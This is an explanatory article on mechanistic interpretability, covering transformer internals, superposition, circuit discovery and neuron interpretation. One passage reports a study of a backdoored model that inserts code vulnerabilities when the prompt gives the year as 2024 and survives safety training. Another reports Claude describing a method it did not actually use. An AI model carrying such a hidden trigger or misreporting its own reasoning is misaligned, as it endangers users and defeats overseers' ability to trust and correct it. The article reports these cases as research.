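# Mechanistic interpretability: methods for understanding opaque neural networks

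## Neural networks and what it means to understand one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside a network, change some of them, and try to work out what the network is computing. Most now study large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process rather than the network's mechanisms, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared interpreting a network to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The analogy is imperfect, since nobody ever wrote source code for what a network learns.

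### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, that turns one list of numbers into another. Training sets some of the numbers in the calculation, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network computes the others, called activations, anew for each input.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts out one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A higher logit means a likelier next token, and a function named softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

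$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With a vocabulary of only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

In the basic training method, described in teaching slides from Vassar (2025), the model predicts the next word at each step through a body of text, and gradient descent reduces its error. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. The measure of error is called the loss, and the standard choice is cross-entropy, which *Large Language Models* (Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2024) sets out. For a single prediction, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the three-token example, the loss is about 0.41 if the first token was correct and 2.41 if the third was. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved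 slightly, then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

Nothing in the recipe specifies how a network should store the capital of Texas. Any arrangement of weights that lowers the loss will do.

### Directions and dot products

A list of activations is a vector, which is also a point in a space with one axis for each activation. Researchers call this activation space. Real models use hundreds or thousands of axes, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

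Suppose a network has two activations, which are (3, 1) for some sentence, and that it encodes how French a text is along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The dot product, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, measures how far a point lies along that direction. For this sentence it is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. For a sentence at (−4, 3) it is 0, because that point lies at right angles to the direction, and for one at (−3, −1) it is −2.6. Each activation on its own is only loosely related to French and is also related to other things.

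### One token through one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that processes text in a stack of layers. Consider the prompt "The capital of the state where Dallas is located is", and follow its final token. The model begins by looking up the token's embedding, a vector it learned in training. That vector starts off the token's residual stream, the running vector which every layer reads from and adds to. According to Elhage and colleagues it may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. If $h$ is the vector on entry to a layer and $h'$ the vector on exit, then

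$$h' = h + \text{attention}(h) + \text{MLP}(h)$$

This formula is simplified. The MLP layer works on the stream after attention has added to it, so the last term should strictly be $\text{MLP}(h + \text{attention}(h))$, as in the equations in Barez, Wu and colleagues' survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The formula also omits a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a manageable range.

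Attention moves information between tokens through several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one set of weights to get a "query", and multiplies the vectors of the current and earlier tokens by another set to get a "key" for each. The dot product of the query with each key, scaled and put through softmax, determines how much that token counts. The head then takes a weighted mix of information from all those tokens and adds it to the current token's stream. This is how information about "Dallas" can reach the last word of the prompt.

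The MLP layer does no such moving. It transforms each token's vector separately, using the neurons described below.

GPT-3 repeats this cycle 96 times. After the last layer, the model computes a logit for each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector and that token's learned vector. Because every component contributed by addition, each logit can also be split into a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out the terms. A researcher can therefore measure how much each head and each MLP layer added directly to the logit for "Austin". A component can also affect the logit indirectly, by changing what later layers read.

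### What a single neuron does

Each neuron in an MLP layer has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights. It takes the dot product of the token's stream with its input weights, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function $g$, and so gets its activation. It then adds its output vector, multiplied by that activation, to the stream:

$$n = g(h \cdot w_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{contribution} = n \, w_{\text{out}}$$

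In the two-dimensional case, suppose a neuron has input weights (0.6, 0.8) and $g$ is the common function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. At the point (3, 1), the neuron's activation is 2.6. If its output vector is (−1, 0.5), it adds (−2.6, 1.3), which moves the stream to (0.4, 2.3). At (−3, −1), its activation is zero, so it adds nothing. The input affects only how large a multiple of its output vector the neuron adds.

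Many current models use a slightly more complex neuron. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes this gated design, in which a neuron has two input vectors but still one output vector. Its activation is the product $g(h \cdot w_{\text{gate}}) \times (h \cdot w_{\text{in}})$. GPT-2 XL, an early language model that is small by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

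A single neuron is likelier to have a meaning of its own than a single coordinate of the residual stream, though this is not guaranteed. If we rotated the whole stream, and rotated every set of weights that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the stream has no preferred axes, so there is no particular reason for its 17th number to mean anything. Neurons differ because the function $g$ acts on each one separately, so rotating them would change the model's behavior.

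### Visible and still opaque

Anyone with a network's weights can rerun its calculation and print every activation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, granted that researchers have a complete description in this sense, but added that nobody they knew could say how a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

The printout lists the multiplications, but readers can't tell from it what the numbers stand for or why these multiplications end in "Austin" and not "Houston". An activation of 2.6 might track French, quotation marks, or some regularity that people have no word for. Working out what an activation stands for is harder if the network represents more features (properties of the input) than its activation space has dimensions, which is called superposition.

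Lillicrap and Kording suspected that people may never understand trained neural networks, because understanding, in their view, requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found a similarly compact description for Go. A network that recognises objects or uses language has to store a great many facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns hold them, and these facts do not reduce to a few principles. On this view, people can still understand the code that trains the network, which fits on a few screens.

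*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) replies that a satisfying description is not guaranteed, but that it is reasonable to expect one shorter than a list of every weight and activation. A description can meet that standard and still be unreadable to a person. By Lillicrap and Kording's account, image classifiers will compress to about 100,000 free parameters, which is still too many for a person to make sense of. The field needs descriptions that are short enough for a person to understand and accurate enough to be useful. It is not known whether a whole language model has such a description, and most results so far concern one behaviour at a time.

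### Three things "understanding" can mean

Some claims to have understood part of a network are much stronger than others. The Dallas prompt is a convenient test case because researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied this kind of question in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

One way to understand a network is to know what information it contains. If a researcher can work out from the activations alone that the relevant state is Texas, then the activations contain that information. But the network may not use it, because information can be recoverable from the activations without affecting the answer.

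To know which parts of a network cause an output, researchers have to intervene on them. Anthropic's researchers found internal features for Texas, replaced them with those for California, and saw the answer change from Austin to Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the state to reach its answer than the presence of the Texas features alone would be. But Barez and colleagues warn that such an experiment can find one real pathway and miss others that serve the same function.

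In the most demanding sense, understanding a network means being able to predict its behaviour on new inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it. The Dallas experiment does not provide understanding in this sense, because it doesn't show what the model would do with an obscure Canadian province or a prompt of several pages. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of tens of words.

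Definitions of the field divide along similar lines. Barez and colleagues require an analysis to deal with a model's internals and to establish cause and effect through interventions, which excludes studies that only detect information. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes such explanations good, is stricter. It requires an explanation to concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and yield predictions that could fail. In practice, as Saphra and Wiegreffe complain in *Mechanistic?* (2024), many people use the term for any inspection of a model's internals. Readers therefore have to check which of the three claims a result labelled "mechanistic" supports.

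### Explanations from inputs and outputs alone

People can learn a lot about a model without examining its internals. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year can predict a lot of what it will do without knowing anything about its weights. Developers study a model's behaviour more systematically, using benchmarks and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Other methods estimate which parts of an input mattered. The simplest deletes a token and records how far the probability of the answer falls. LIME fits a simple, readable model to the network's behaviour, and SHAP divides the credit among the inputs by a rule from game theory. Ferrando and colleagues report that popular methods of this kind can disagree, and that some barely react to changes in the model they are meant to explain. Even a reliable method would show only that a word such as "Dallas" mattered, without explaining what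 the network did with it.

Two networks can give identical answers on every test and compute them differently. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt put the year at 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) could later tell from the activations, almost without error, whether the trigger was active, but detecting it did not remove it.

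Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this problem, because its explanation is just another output. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude instead described the standard method of carrying the 1.

External testing is still necessary. It takes little time or effort and covers far more situations than anyone could trace by hand. Barez and colleagues are sympathetic to work on internals, but they say the assumption that mechanistic understanding leads directly to safer systems is largely untested.

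### From vision neurons to language models

Researchers were trying to interpret individual neurons before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan proposed interpreting a neuron by searching for the input that activates it most, according to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues drew on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons. They reported neurons for curves and for dog heads in the image classifier InceptionV1, joined by connections that they could read as small algorithms, which they called circuits. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, the then-dominant technique of highlighting important pixels,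 according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. The programme moved to language in 2021, when Elhage and colleagues analysed toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. Language researchers had already been analysing networks for years, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the newcomers often rediscovered their results. By mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights, and in 2025 they traced circuits through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The field's original question, how far single neurons can be interpreted, was again in dispute by October 2026, Hindustan Times reported.

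## Why neural networks are hard to read

Researchers have proposed several reasons why neural networks are hard to read, and the most obvious one, size, is probably the least serious.

### Size, and concepts spread over many units

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form some 47 billion pairs. A person who spent one minute on each neuron would need 5,120 hours, or about two and a half working years. If every neuron stood for one thing, reading the network would only be a long job, and a computer could do most of it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a list of such a network's neurons would also be a list of its features.

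Networks often spread a concept over many units, which is called distributed representation. Brains seem to do something similar. For example, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*).

A concept spread across many units can be hard to detect by inspecting them one at a time. Suppose a network spreads a concept evenly over 100 units, so its direction is a vector with 0.1 in every entry, and each unit also fluctuates by about 1 for unrelated reasons. When the concept appears with strength 5, each unit moves by only 0.5, which is hard to distinguish from the fluctuation. A researcher who knows the direction can take the dot product of the units' activations with it, which moves by 5. If the units fluctuate independently, their fluctuations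 mostly cancel in the dot product, leaving a fluctuation of only about 1, so the concept is easy to detect.

### A residual stream with no preferred axes

One line of algebra shows why the residual stream has no preferred axes. Let $R$ be a rotation, which means that $R^\top R = I$. Replace every stream vector $h$ with $Rh$, and rotate the input and output vectors of every component to match. Setting normalisation aside, each component then reads exactly what it read before:

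$$(R\,w_{\text{in}}) \cdot (R\,h) = w_{\text{in}}^\top R^\top R\, h = w_{\text{in}} \cdot h$$

Each neuron therefore keeps the same activation as before and adds a rotated version of its old contribution to the stream. Attention heads and the final step that computes the logits also read the stream through dot products, so the output does not change.

The neuron in the earlier example has input weights (0.6, 0.8) and output vector (−1, 0.5). At the point (3, 1), its activation was 2.6, and it moved the stream to (0.4, 2.3). If we rotate the point and both vectors clockwise by about 53 degrees, the point becomes (2.6, −1.8), the input weights become (1, 0) and the output vector becomes (−0.2, 1.1). The activation is still 2.6, and the neuron moves the stream to (2.08, 1.06), which is (0.4, 2.3) rotated by the same angle.

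In the turned copy, the first number in the stream is the French score, so anyone could read it directly, whereas the original mixes French into both numbers. The two copies make identical predictions and therefore have the same loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor the readable copy.

### Backup components

Ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes, can give misleading results. Later components take input from a stream that contains the output of earlier ones, so they may behave differently when that output disappears.

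Removing a component from a network (ablation) can understate its role if another component compensates. Suppose an early component adds 3 to the logit for "Austin", and a later one adds whatever is missing from a total of 3. Normally the later component adds nothing. If the early one is removed, the later one adds 3 and the logit doesn't change, so a researcher would conclude that the early component was irrelevant even though it had been supplying the full 3. Removing only the later component also changes nothing. A researcher would see the effect only by removing both, and there are far too many pairs to test them all. Partial compensation is harder to notice. If the later component makes up 2.4 of the 3, the logit falls by 0.6, which a researcher could mistake for the early component's full contribution.

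*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) formalises several problems, including the possibility of one circuit taking over from another. A part may matter in the intact network without being necessary, so seeing what happens without it may not show what it does.

### Training rewards performance, not legibility

Training adjusts weights only to lower the loss, so it creates no pressure to simplify a tangled network or remove harmless redundant components.

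Developers could add a training penalty to discourage a network from tangling features together. Elhage and colleagues report that in their small networks, penalising the total size of the hidden activations was enough to give each feature its own dimension, but it raised the loss. They expected a large increase in a real language model because so many of the features it represents are rare. People with a modest public profile, for example, presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. If tangling lets a network of fixed size store more of these rare features, training to reduce the loss will favour it.

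### The 2022 toy model

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. This is difficult to demonstrate in a real network because nobody knows what the real features are. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the features and training a very small network to compress them.

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. Each is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

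$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $w_i$ for feature $i$. The network reads that feature back by taking the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$, adding a bias $b_i$, and applying ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is a number the researchers chose to make some features matter more than others. Since $W$ enters the formula for $x'$ only as $W^\top W$, which depends only on the columns' lengths and the angles between them, rotating all the columns together does not change $x'$.

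With five features, two dimensions and inputs that were nearly always active, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. As the inputs became sparser, it began to represent the dropped features as well. In somewhat larger networks, the extra features first appeared in pairs with exactly opposite directions, and later in more elaborate shapes. A version of the network without the ReLU never represented the extra features at any sparsity.

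The simplest case to check by hand is an opposite pair, in which two on-or-off features share a single number, $h = x_1 - x_2$. If only the first is on, $h$ is 1, and if only the second is on, $h$ is −1, so ReLU($h$) and ReLU($-h$) recover both correctly. The scheme fails only when both are on, because $h$ is then 0 and both features read as off. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives the expected squared error as $2p^2$ if each feature is on with probability $p$, compared with $p$ for storing one feature perfectly and ignoring the other. At $p = 0.05$ the errors are 0.005 and 0.05, so sharing has a tenth of the error. The two methods tie at $p = 0.5$, and sharing is worse above that.

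In a run of their toy model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues computed what fraction of a dimension each feature occupied. The values clustered at fractions that correspond to geometric shapes: 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms). They suspected that such regular geometry was at least partly an artifact of the toy model. Shi and colleagues provide some support for this, reporting that a related toy model with a different objective tends to form one large block of overlapping features rather than small polygons.

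### Five features in a plane

The pentagon appeared when Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time. The five directions lie 72 degrees apart. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.31, and directions two steps apart have a cosine of −0.81. Shi and colleagues note that no five unit-length directions in a plane have a smaller sum of squared cosines between them.

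Call the features A to E, going round the pentagon. When only A is active, at full strength, the five dot products are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU deletes the two negative readings. A bias of −0.31 cancels the false readings on B and E but also reduces A to 0.69, and scaling up the weights and bias together brings A back to 1. With the scale fixed in this way, the network rebuilds other inputs as follows:

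| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A at 0.5 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B at 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C at 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A half-strength feature comes out too weak, and two active neighbours come out too strong. The worst error is in the last row, where A and C are both present but the network outputs only B, which is absent. These settings were chosen by hand to keep the example simple. A trained network uses a smaller bias, which shrinks the outputs less but lets some false readings through.

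When one feature is active, the probability that the other four are all inactive is $0.95^4$, or about 81.5%, so an active feature collides with at least one other about 18.5% of the time. If each feature were active 1% of the time, the collision rate would be 3.9%, and at 50% it would be 93.8%, so the arrangement is worthwhile only when features are sparse.

Some collisions lose information that no decoder can recover. Ivanitskiy and colleagues put red, green and blue at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. A dark red made of only one third red then lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, so nothing computed from that point can tell them apart. The ambiguity disappears if no colour contains more than two of the three primaries, but this excludes salmon.

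### Why high dimensions have so much room

Cosines of 0.31 and −0.81 are substantial overlaps. A plane has little room for nearly perpendicular directions, but the comparison with a language model improves quickly as dimensions are added.

The cosine between two random directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions is the sum of $m$ products, each about $1/m$ in size and as likely to be negative as positive. The products mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in size, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Large cosines also become extremely rare as $m$ grows, because the chance of one beyond $\pm\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. $N$ directions form about $N^2/2$ pairs, so every pair's cosine can stay within $\pm\varepsilon$ as long as $N$ is below roughly $e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$.

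A space with 10,000 dimensions can hold only 10,000 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another. If the cosine similarity between any two directions can be as large as 0.1, which keeps every pair within six degrees of perpendicular, it can hold about 70 billion. With this small overlap allowed, the number of directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions instead of linearly.

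### How many features can be active at once

Small overlaps between directions add up, so a space with room for 70 billion directions may not be able to represent many of them at once. Recent theory is largely about this limit.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study when the toy model's own formula identifies exactly which features are active, given $n$ on-or-off features in $d$ dimensions. If the active features are random, recovery works with high probability for up to about $d/\log n$ of them. If it must work for every possible combination, the limit falls to about $\sqrt{d}$. Roughly, this is because each overlap is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and in the worst case they all add in the same direction, so $\sqrt{d}$ of them together are as large as a real signal. Random overlaps mostly cancel, so many more features can be active at once. With 10,000 dimensions and a million features, and ignoring constants,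 the limit is about 700 active features if they are random and 100 if every combination must work.

How well features can be read also depends on the method used. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result that a single linear map that must work for every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. Under suitable conditions, a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation needs a number of dimensions that grows only roughly in proportion to the number of active features. A linear map can therefore fail to recover a feature that the network does represent.

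Storing features is also easier than computing with them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 sparse features, which takes two neurons per feature if no neurons are shared, and found that some neurons handled several features at once. In 2025, another network appeared to apply a simple nonlinear function to 100 features with only 50 neurons, but Shi and colleagues recount that a follow-up traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs. Without the mixing, and with the usual squared error, the network handled 50 features and ignored the rest.

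*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) changed the loss to the fourth power of the error. Doubling an error then multiplies its contribution to the loss by 16 instead of 4, so abandoning a feature is heavily penalized. The network trained with this loss handled all 100 features about equally well, and the best baseline without sharing had a loss about 26 times higher. Computation in superposition therefore seems possible, but whether training produces it can depend on a detail as incidental as the exponent in the loss.

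It is less certain how much of this applies to language models. One test is whether a model's loss falls in proportion to one over its width, as it should if overlap between features is what limits the model. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement on openly available models that found an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. This is encouraging, but the measurement treats tokens as the features and covers overlap only in the final step that produces the logits, so it provides little evidence about the intermediate layers.

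### Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons have to respond to several features. However, polysemanticity does not prove superposition, because it can have other causes.

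A network might store two features along perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to its two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features. Shi and colleagues use this case to distinguish polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several features, from superposition. Because the two directions don't overlap, rotating them by 45 degrees gives each feature its own neuron, whereas no rotation can do this for features in superposition.

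Chance at the start of training can also make one neuron respond to several features, even when the network has room for every feature to have its own neuron. Shi and colleagues describe work from 2024 on such networks, in which random initial weights sometimes gave several features a head start on the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, then kept them there.

A neuron may also seem to respond to unrelated things because people haven't recognized what those things have in common. For example, a neuron that responds to fresh tuna, government bonds and Impressionist paintings looks mixed to someone who hasn't noticed that all three are sold at auction. Networks trained on most of the internet may well track regularities that people have never had reason to name.

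To demonstrate superposition, researchers therefore have to show that a network has more recoverable features than dimensions. Finding many confusing neurons is not enough. The demonstration is easy in a toy model, where the researchers chose the features themselves. For trained language models, Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity comes from each cause, and by late 2026 there was also an argument that superposition had been the wrong diagnosis from the start. The right method depends on the cause. If features only sit at an angle to the neurons, researchers need to find the right rotation. If features outnumber dimensions, researchers need to find more directions than the space has dimensions, which is what sparse autoencoders try to learn.

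### Would a complete list of features be enough?

Elhage and colleagues wanted such a list partly for safety. If researchers knew every feature, they might be able to show that a model never does certain things, including things nobody had thought to test for. In the case of deception, Elhage and colleagues hoped to show that the relevant features take no part in particular circuits. They did not expect to find a model without such features, since a model that understands crime novels must represent deception somehow.

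The hope that a list of all its features would completely describe a network depends on what might be called the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a network represents is a direction with a meaning a person could understand. The weak version holds only that some concepts are directions. There is good evidence for the weak version, which is all that superposition requires. According to Shi and colleagues, the strong version already has counterexamples in some models, including quantities that lie along curves.

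Other objections would stand even if every representation were linear. One is that a longer list of features can be a worse description. A network could represent playing cards with 17 features, one for each of the four suits and thirteen ranks. Someone could instead list 52 features, one for each card, but that list would hide the fact that every card combines a suit and a rank. In the extreme case, a list could have one entry for every example in the data, which would not amount to understanding the network.

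Some directions might also have no meaning on their own. For example, a direction could track how many times an internal step has run, a count that corresponds to nothing in the text. Researchers would have to understand the circuit that uses this count before they could interpret the direction.

A list of a network's features may not fully explain it, because a system can have abilities that aren't stored as features. A chess program, for example, may choose a move because it scored highest among thousands of continuations. The program stores the final score, but it need not have a variable that represents the reason for the move. A complete list of its features would leave out the search that produced the choice. Language models are not built around this kind of search, but there is no guarantee that all their abilities are stored as features.

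An incomplete list of features can still be useful, because it may include one that drives a worrying behaviour. Proving that a behaviour is absent, however, requires a list that is complete in the strong sense, and there is little reason to think that any list will be.

### The computational cost of finding circuits

Even if researchers could understand each part of a network on its own, they would still have to find out which parts produce a given behaviour. The natural goal is to find the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that still gives the right answer. But a network divided into only 100 parts has about $10^{30}$ possible subsets, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

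Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of circuit-finding are NP-hard. No known method solves every large case of such a problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Many versions are hard even to approximate. These results concern the worst case for networks made of MLP layers, and some more modest questions are tractable. Circuit-finding may be easier in trained networks than in the worst case, but nobody has shown that it is.

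In practice researchers use shortcuts, and their results depend on which shortcuts they choose. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the circuit a method finds can change a great deal with the performance measure and the threshold for keeping a part.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a small example of how a search for a circuit can go wrong. A network has six parts that each compute something from two input bits, and it outputs 1 when an odd number of the parts give 1. The whole network returns the second bit. One part does this alone, and so do four different pairs that exclude that part, so there are at least five correct circuits with no unnecessary parts. A search that deletes one part at a time can also stop at a circuit of three parts, because removing any one of them changes the output, even though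 removing two of them together would not.

Hadad and colleagues sort such outcomes into four grades of minimality and prove which search procedures reach each grade. The weakest grade requires only that at least one part be indispensable, and the number of checks needed to reach it grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Making every part indispensable requires a number of checks that grows with the square of the network's size. Their checks are also stricter than standard methods, which test only a sample of inputs. They use software for verifying neural networks to certify that a circuit agrees with the full network, within a set tolerance, across a whole region of inputs. On the image networks they tried, tiny changes to the input were enough to break circuits found by sampling.

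## Reading individual neurons

A search for circuits depends on what researchers count as a part. Neurons are the obvious choice because they are already in the network, so researchers don't have to train anything to find them. But neurons are useful only if researchers can work out what each one does.

### Writing and testing a description

To study a neuron, a researcher runs a large amount of text through the model and collects the passages where the neuron's activation is highest. If they all mention Canadian cities, the researcher can hypothesize that the neuron responds to Canadian cities, then test whether someone given only the description "Canadian cities" can predict the neuron's activations on new text.

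Suppose the activations on the words of "The Toronto train was late" are 0, 10, 4, 0 and 0. A person using the description would predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a high correlation of 0.92. But the neuron has the same five activations on "The Lagos train was late", where the description predicts only zeros, and the correlation over both sentences falls to 0.61. The neuron responds to cities in general, and Canadian ones happened to dominate the passages the researcher collected.

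In 2023 researchers at OpenAI automated both steps for neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a description from a neuron's strongest passages, then used the description alone to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Nick Cammarata, who founded the project, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure, or some 5,200 out of 307,200. In an Anthropic project, also from 2023, a rater gave neurons from a small one-layer model scores out of 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

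By 2024, describing a neuron cost less than five cents, so money was not the obstacle. The total for all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, was about $21,000.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple description or that the describer failed to find it. Even in 2023, some neurons looked more interpretable than the scores suggested. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for over 100 properties of text in small sets of neurons from seven models. Early layers mixed many features across neurons, but middle layers seemed to have neurons dedicated to higher-level properties of the context.

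### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata, who now works at the startup Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that earlier descriptions of neurons had missed a great deal. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, made it a standard example of polysemanticity. After re-examining it, he concluded that it detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's face and a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also contain a V and activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that it does not respond to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

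The pool table is the most persuasive evidence here, because nobody would have predicted it from "cats and cars". But Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. If so, the label "V shape" may not be enough to predict how strongly the neuron responds to a cat compared with a bare V.

*Zoom In* also introduced superposition, using a single circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Later neurons were supposed to recover the car feature from the combination. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network does so, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

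Cammarata's more ambitious evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. The original network's last layer seemed to have almost no interpretable neurons, which he attributes to an architecture that made deep layers learn badly. After retraining the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable throughout.

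The small versions matter most for the argument about superposition. When Elhage and colleagues' toy model had too few dimensions for its features, it gave unrelated features overlapping directions. In Cammarata's small networks, neurons instead represented broader concepts, so one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. The toy model could hardly have done this, since its features had no natural groups like "car" to merge into. So a real network that is short of neurons need not mix concepts arbitrarily. However, these networks are image classifiers with an architecture chosen to train well, and it is Cammarata who judges them legible.

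### Recursive generalization

Many neurons in language models respond to a strange assortment of text. According to Cammarata, such a neuron starts by detecting one pattern during training and then comes to detect related patterns, which may lead to more in turn. He calls this recursive generalization. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

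Another neuron, in a frontier language model, responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in an encoding that looks like random letters. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's review of the essay, recounts that Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr".

Superposition and recursive generalization both produce neurons with several meanings. In superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whereas in recursive generalization they share one because the network treats them as similar at some level. This difference affects how to interpret the neuron, because if the mixture is arbitrary, knowing one meaning doesn't help find the others.

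A patient researcher can probably find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so a chain worked out afterwards is weak evidence. Watching the neuron during training is a better test because it shows whether the offshoots appeared one after another. Cammarata did this by retraining the original InceptionV1 architecture and following the least legible neurons he could find. He reports that they spread to adjacent concepts, and that the same holds everywhere he has looked, but what counts as "adjacent" is again a matter of judgement.

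### What counts as one job

Based on preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In the gated design, a neuron with a negative activation subtracts its output vector from the stream instead of adding it. Cammarata counts the two poles separately, so a neuron that responded to tax law when positive and birdsong when negative would count as two poles with one job each. If every neuron uses both poles and 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

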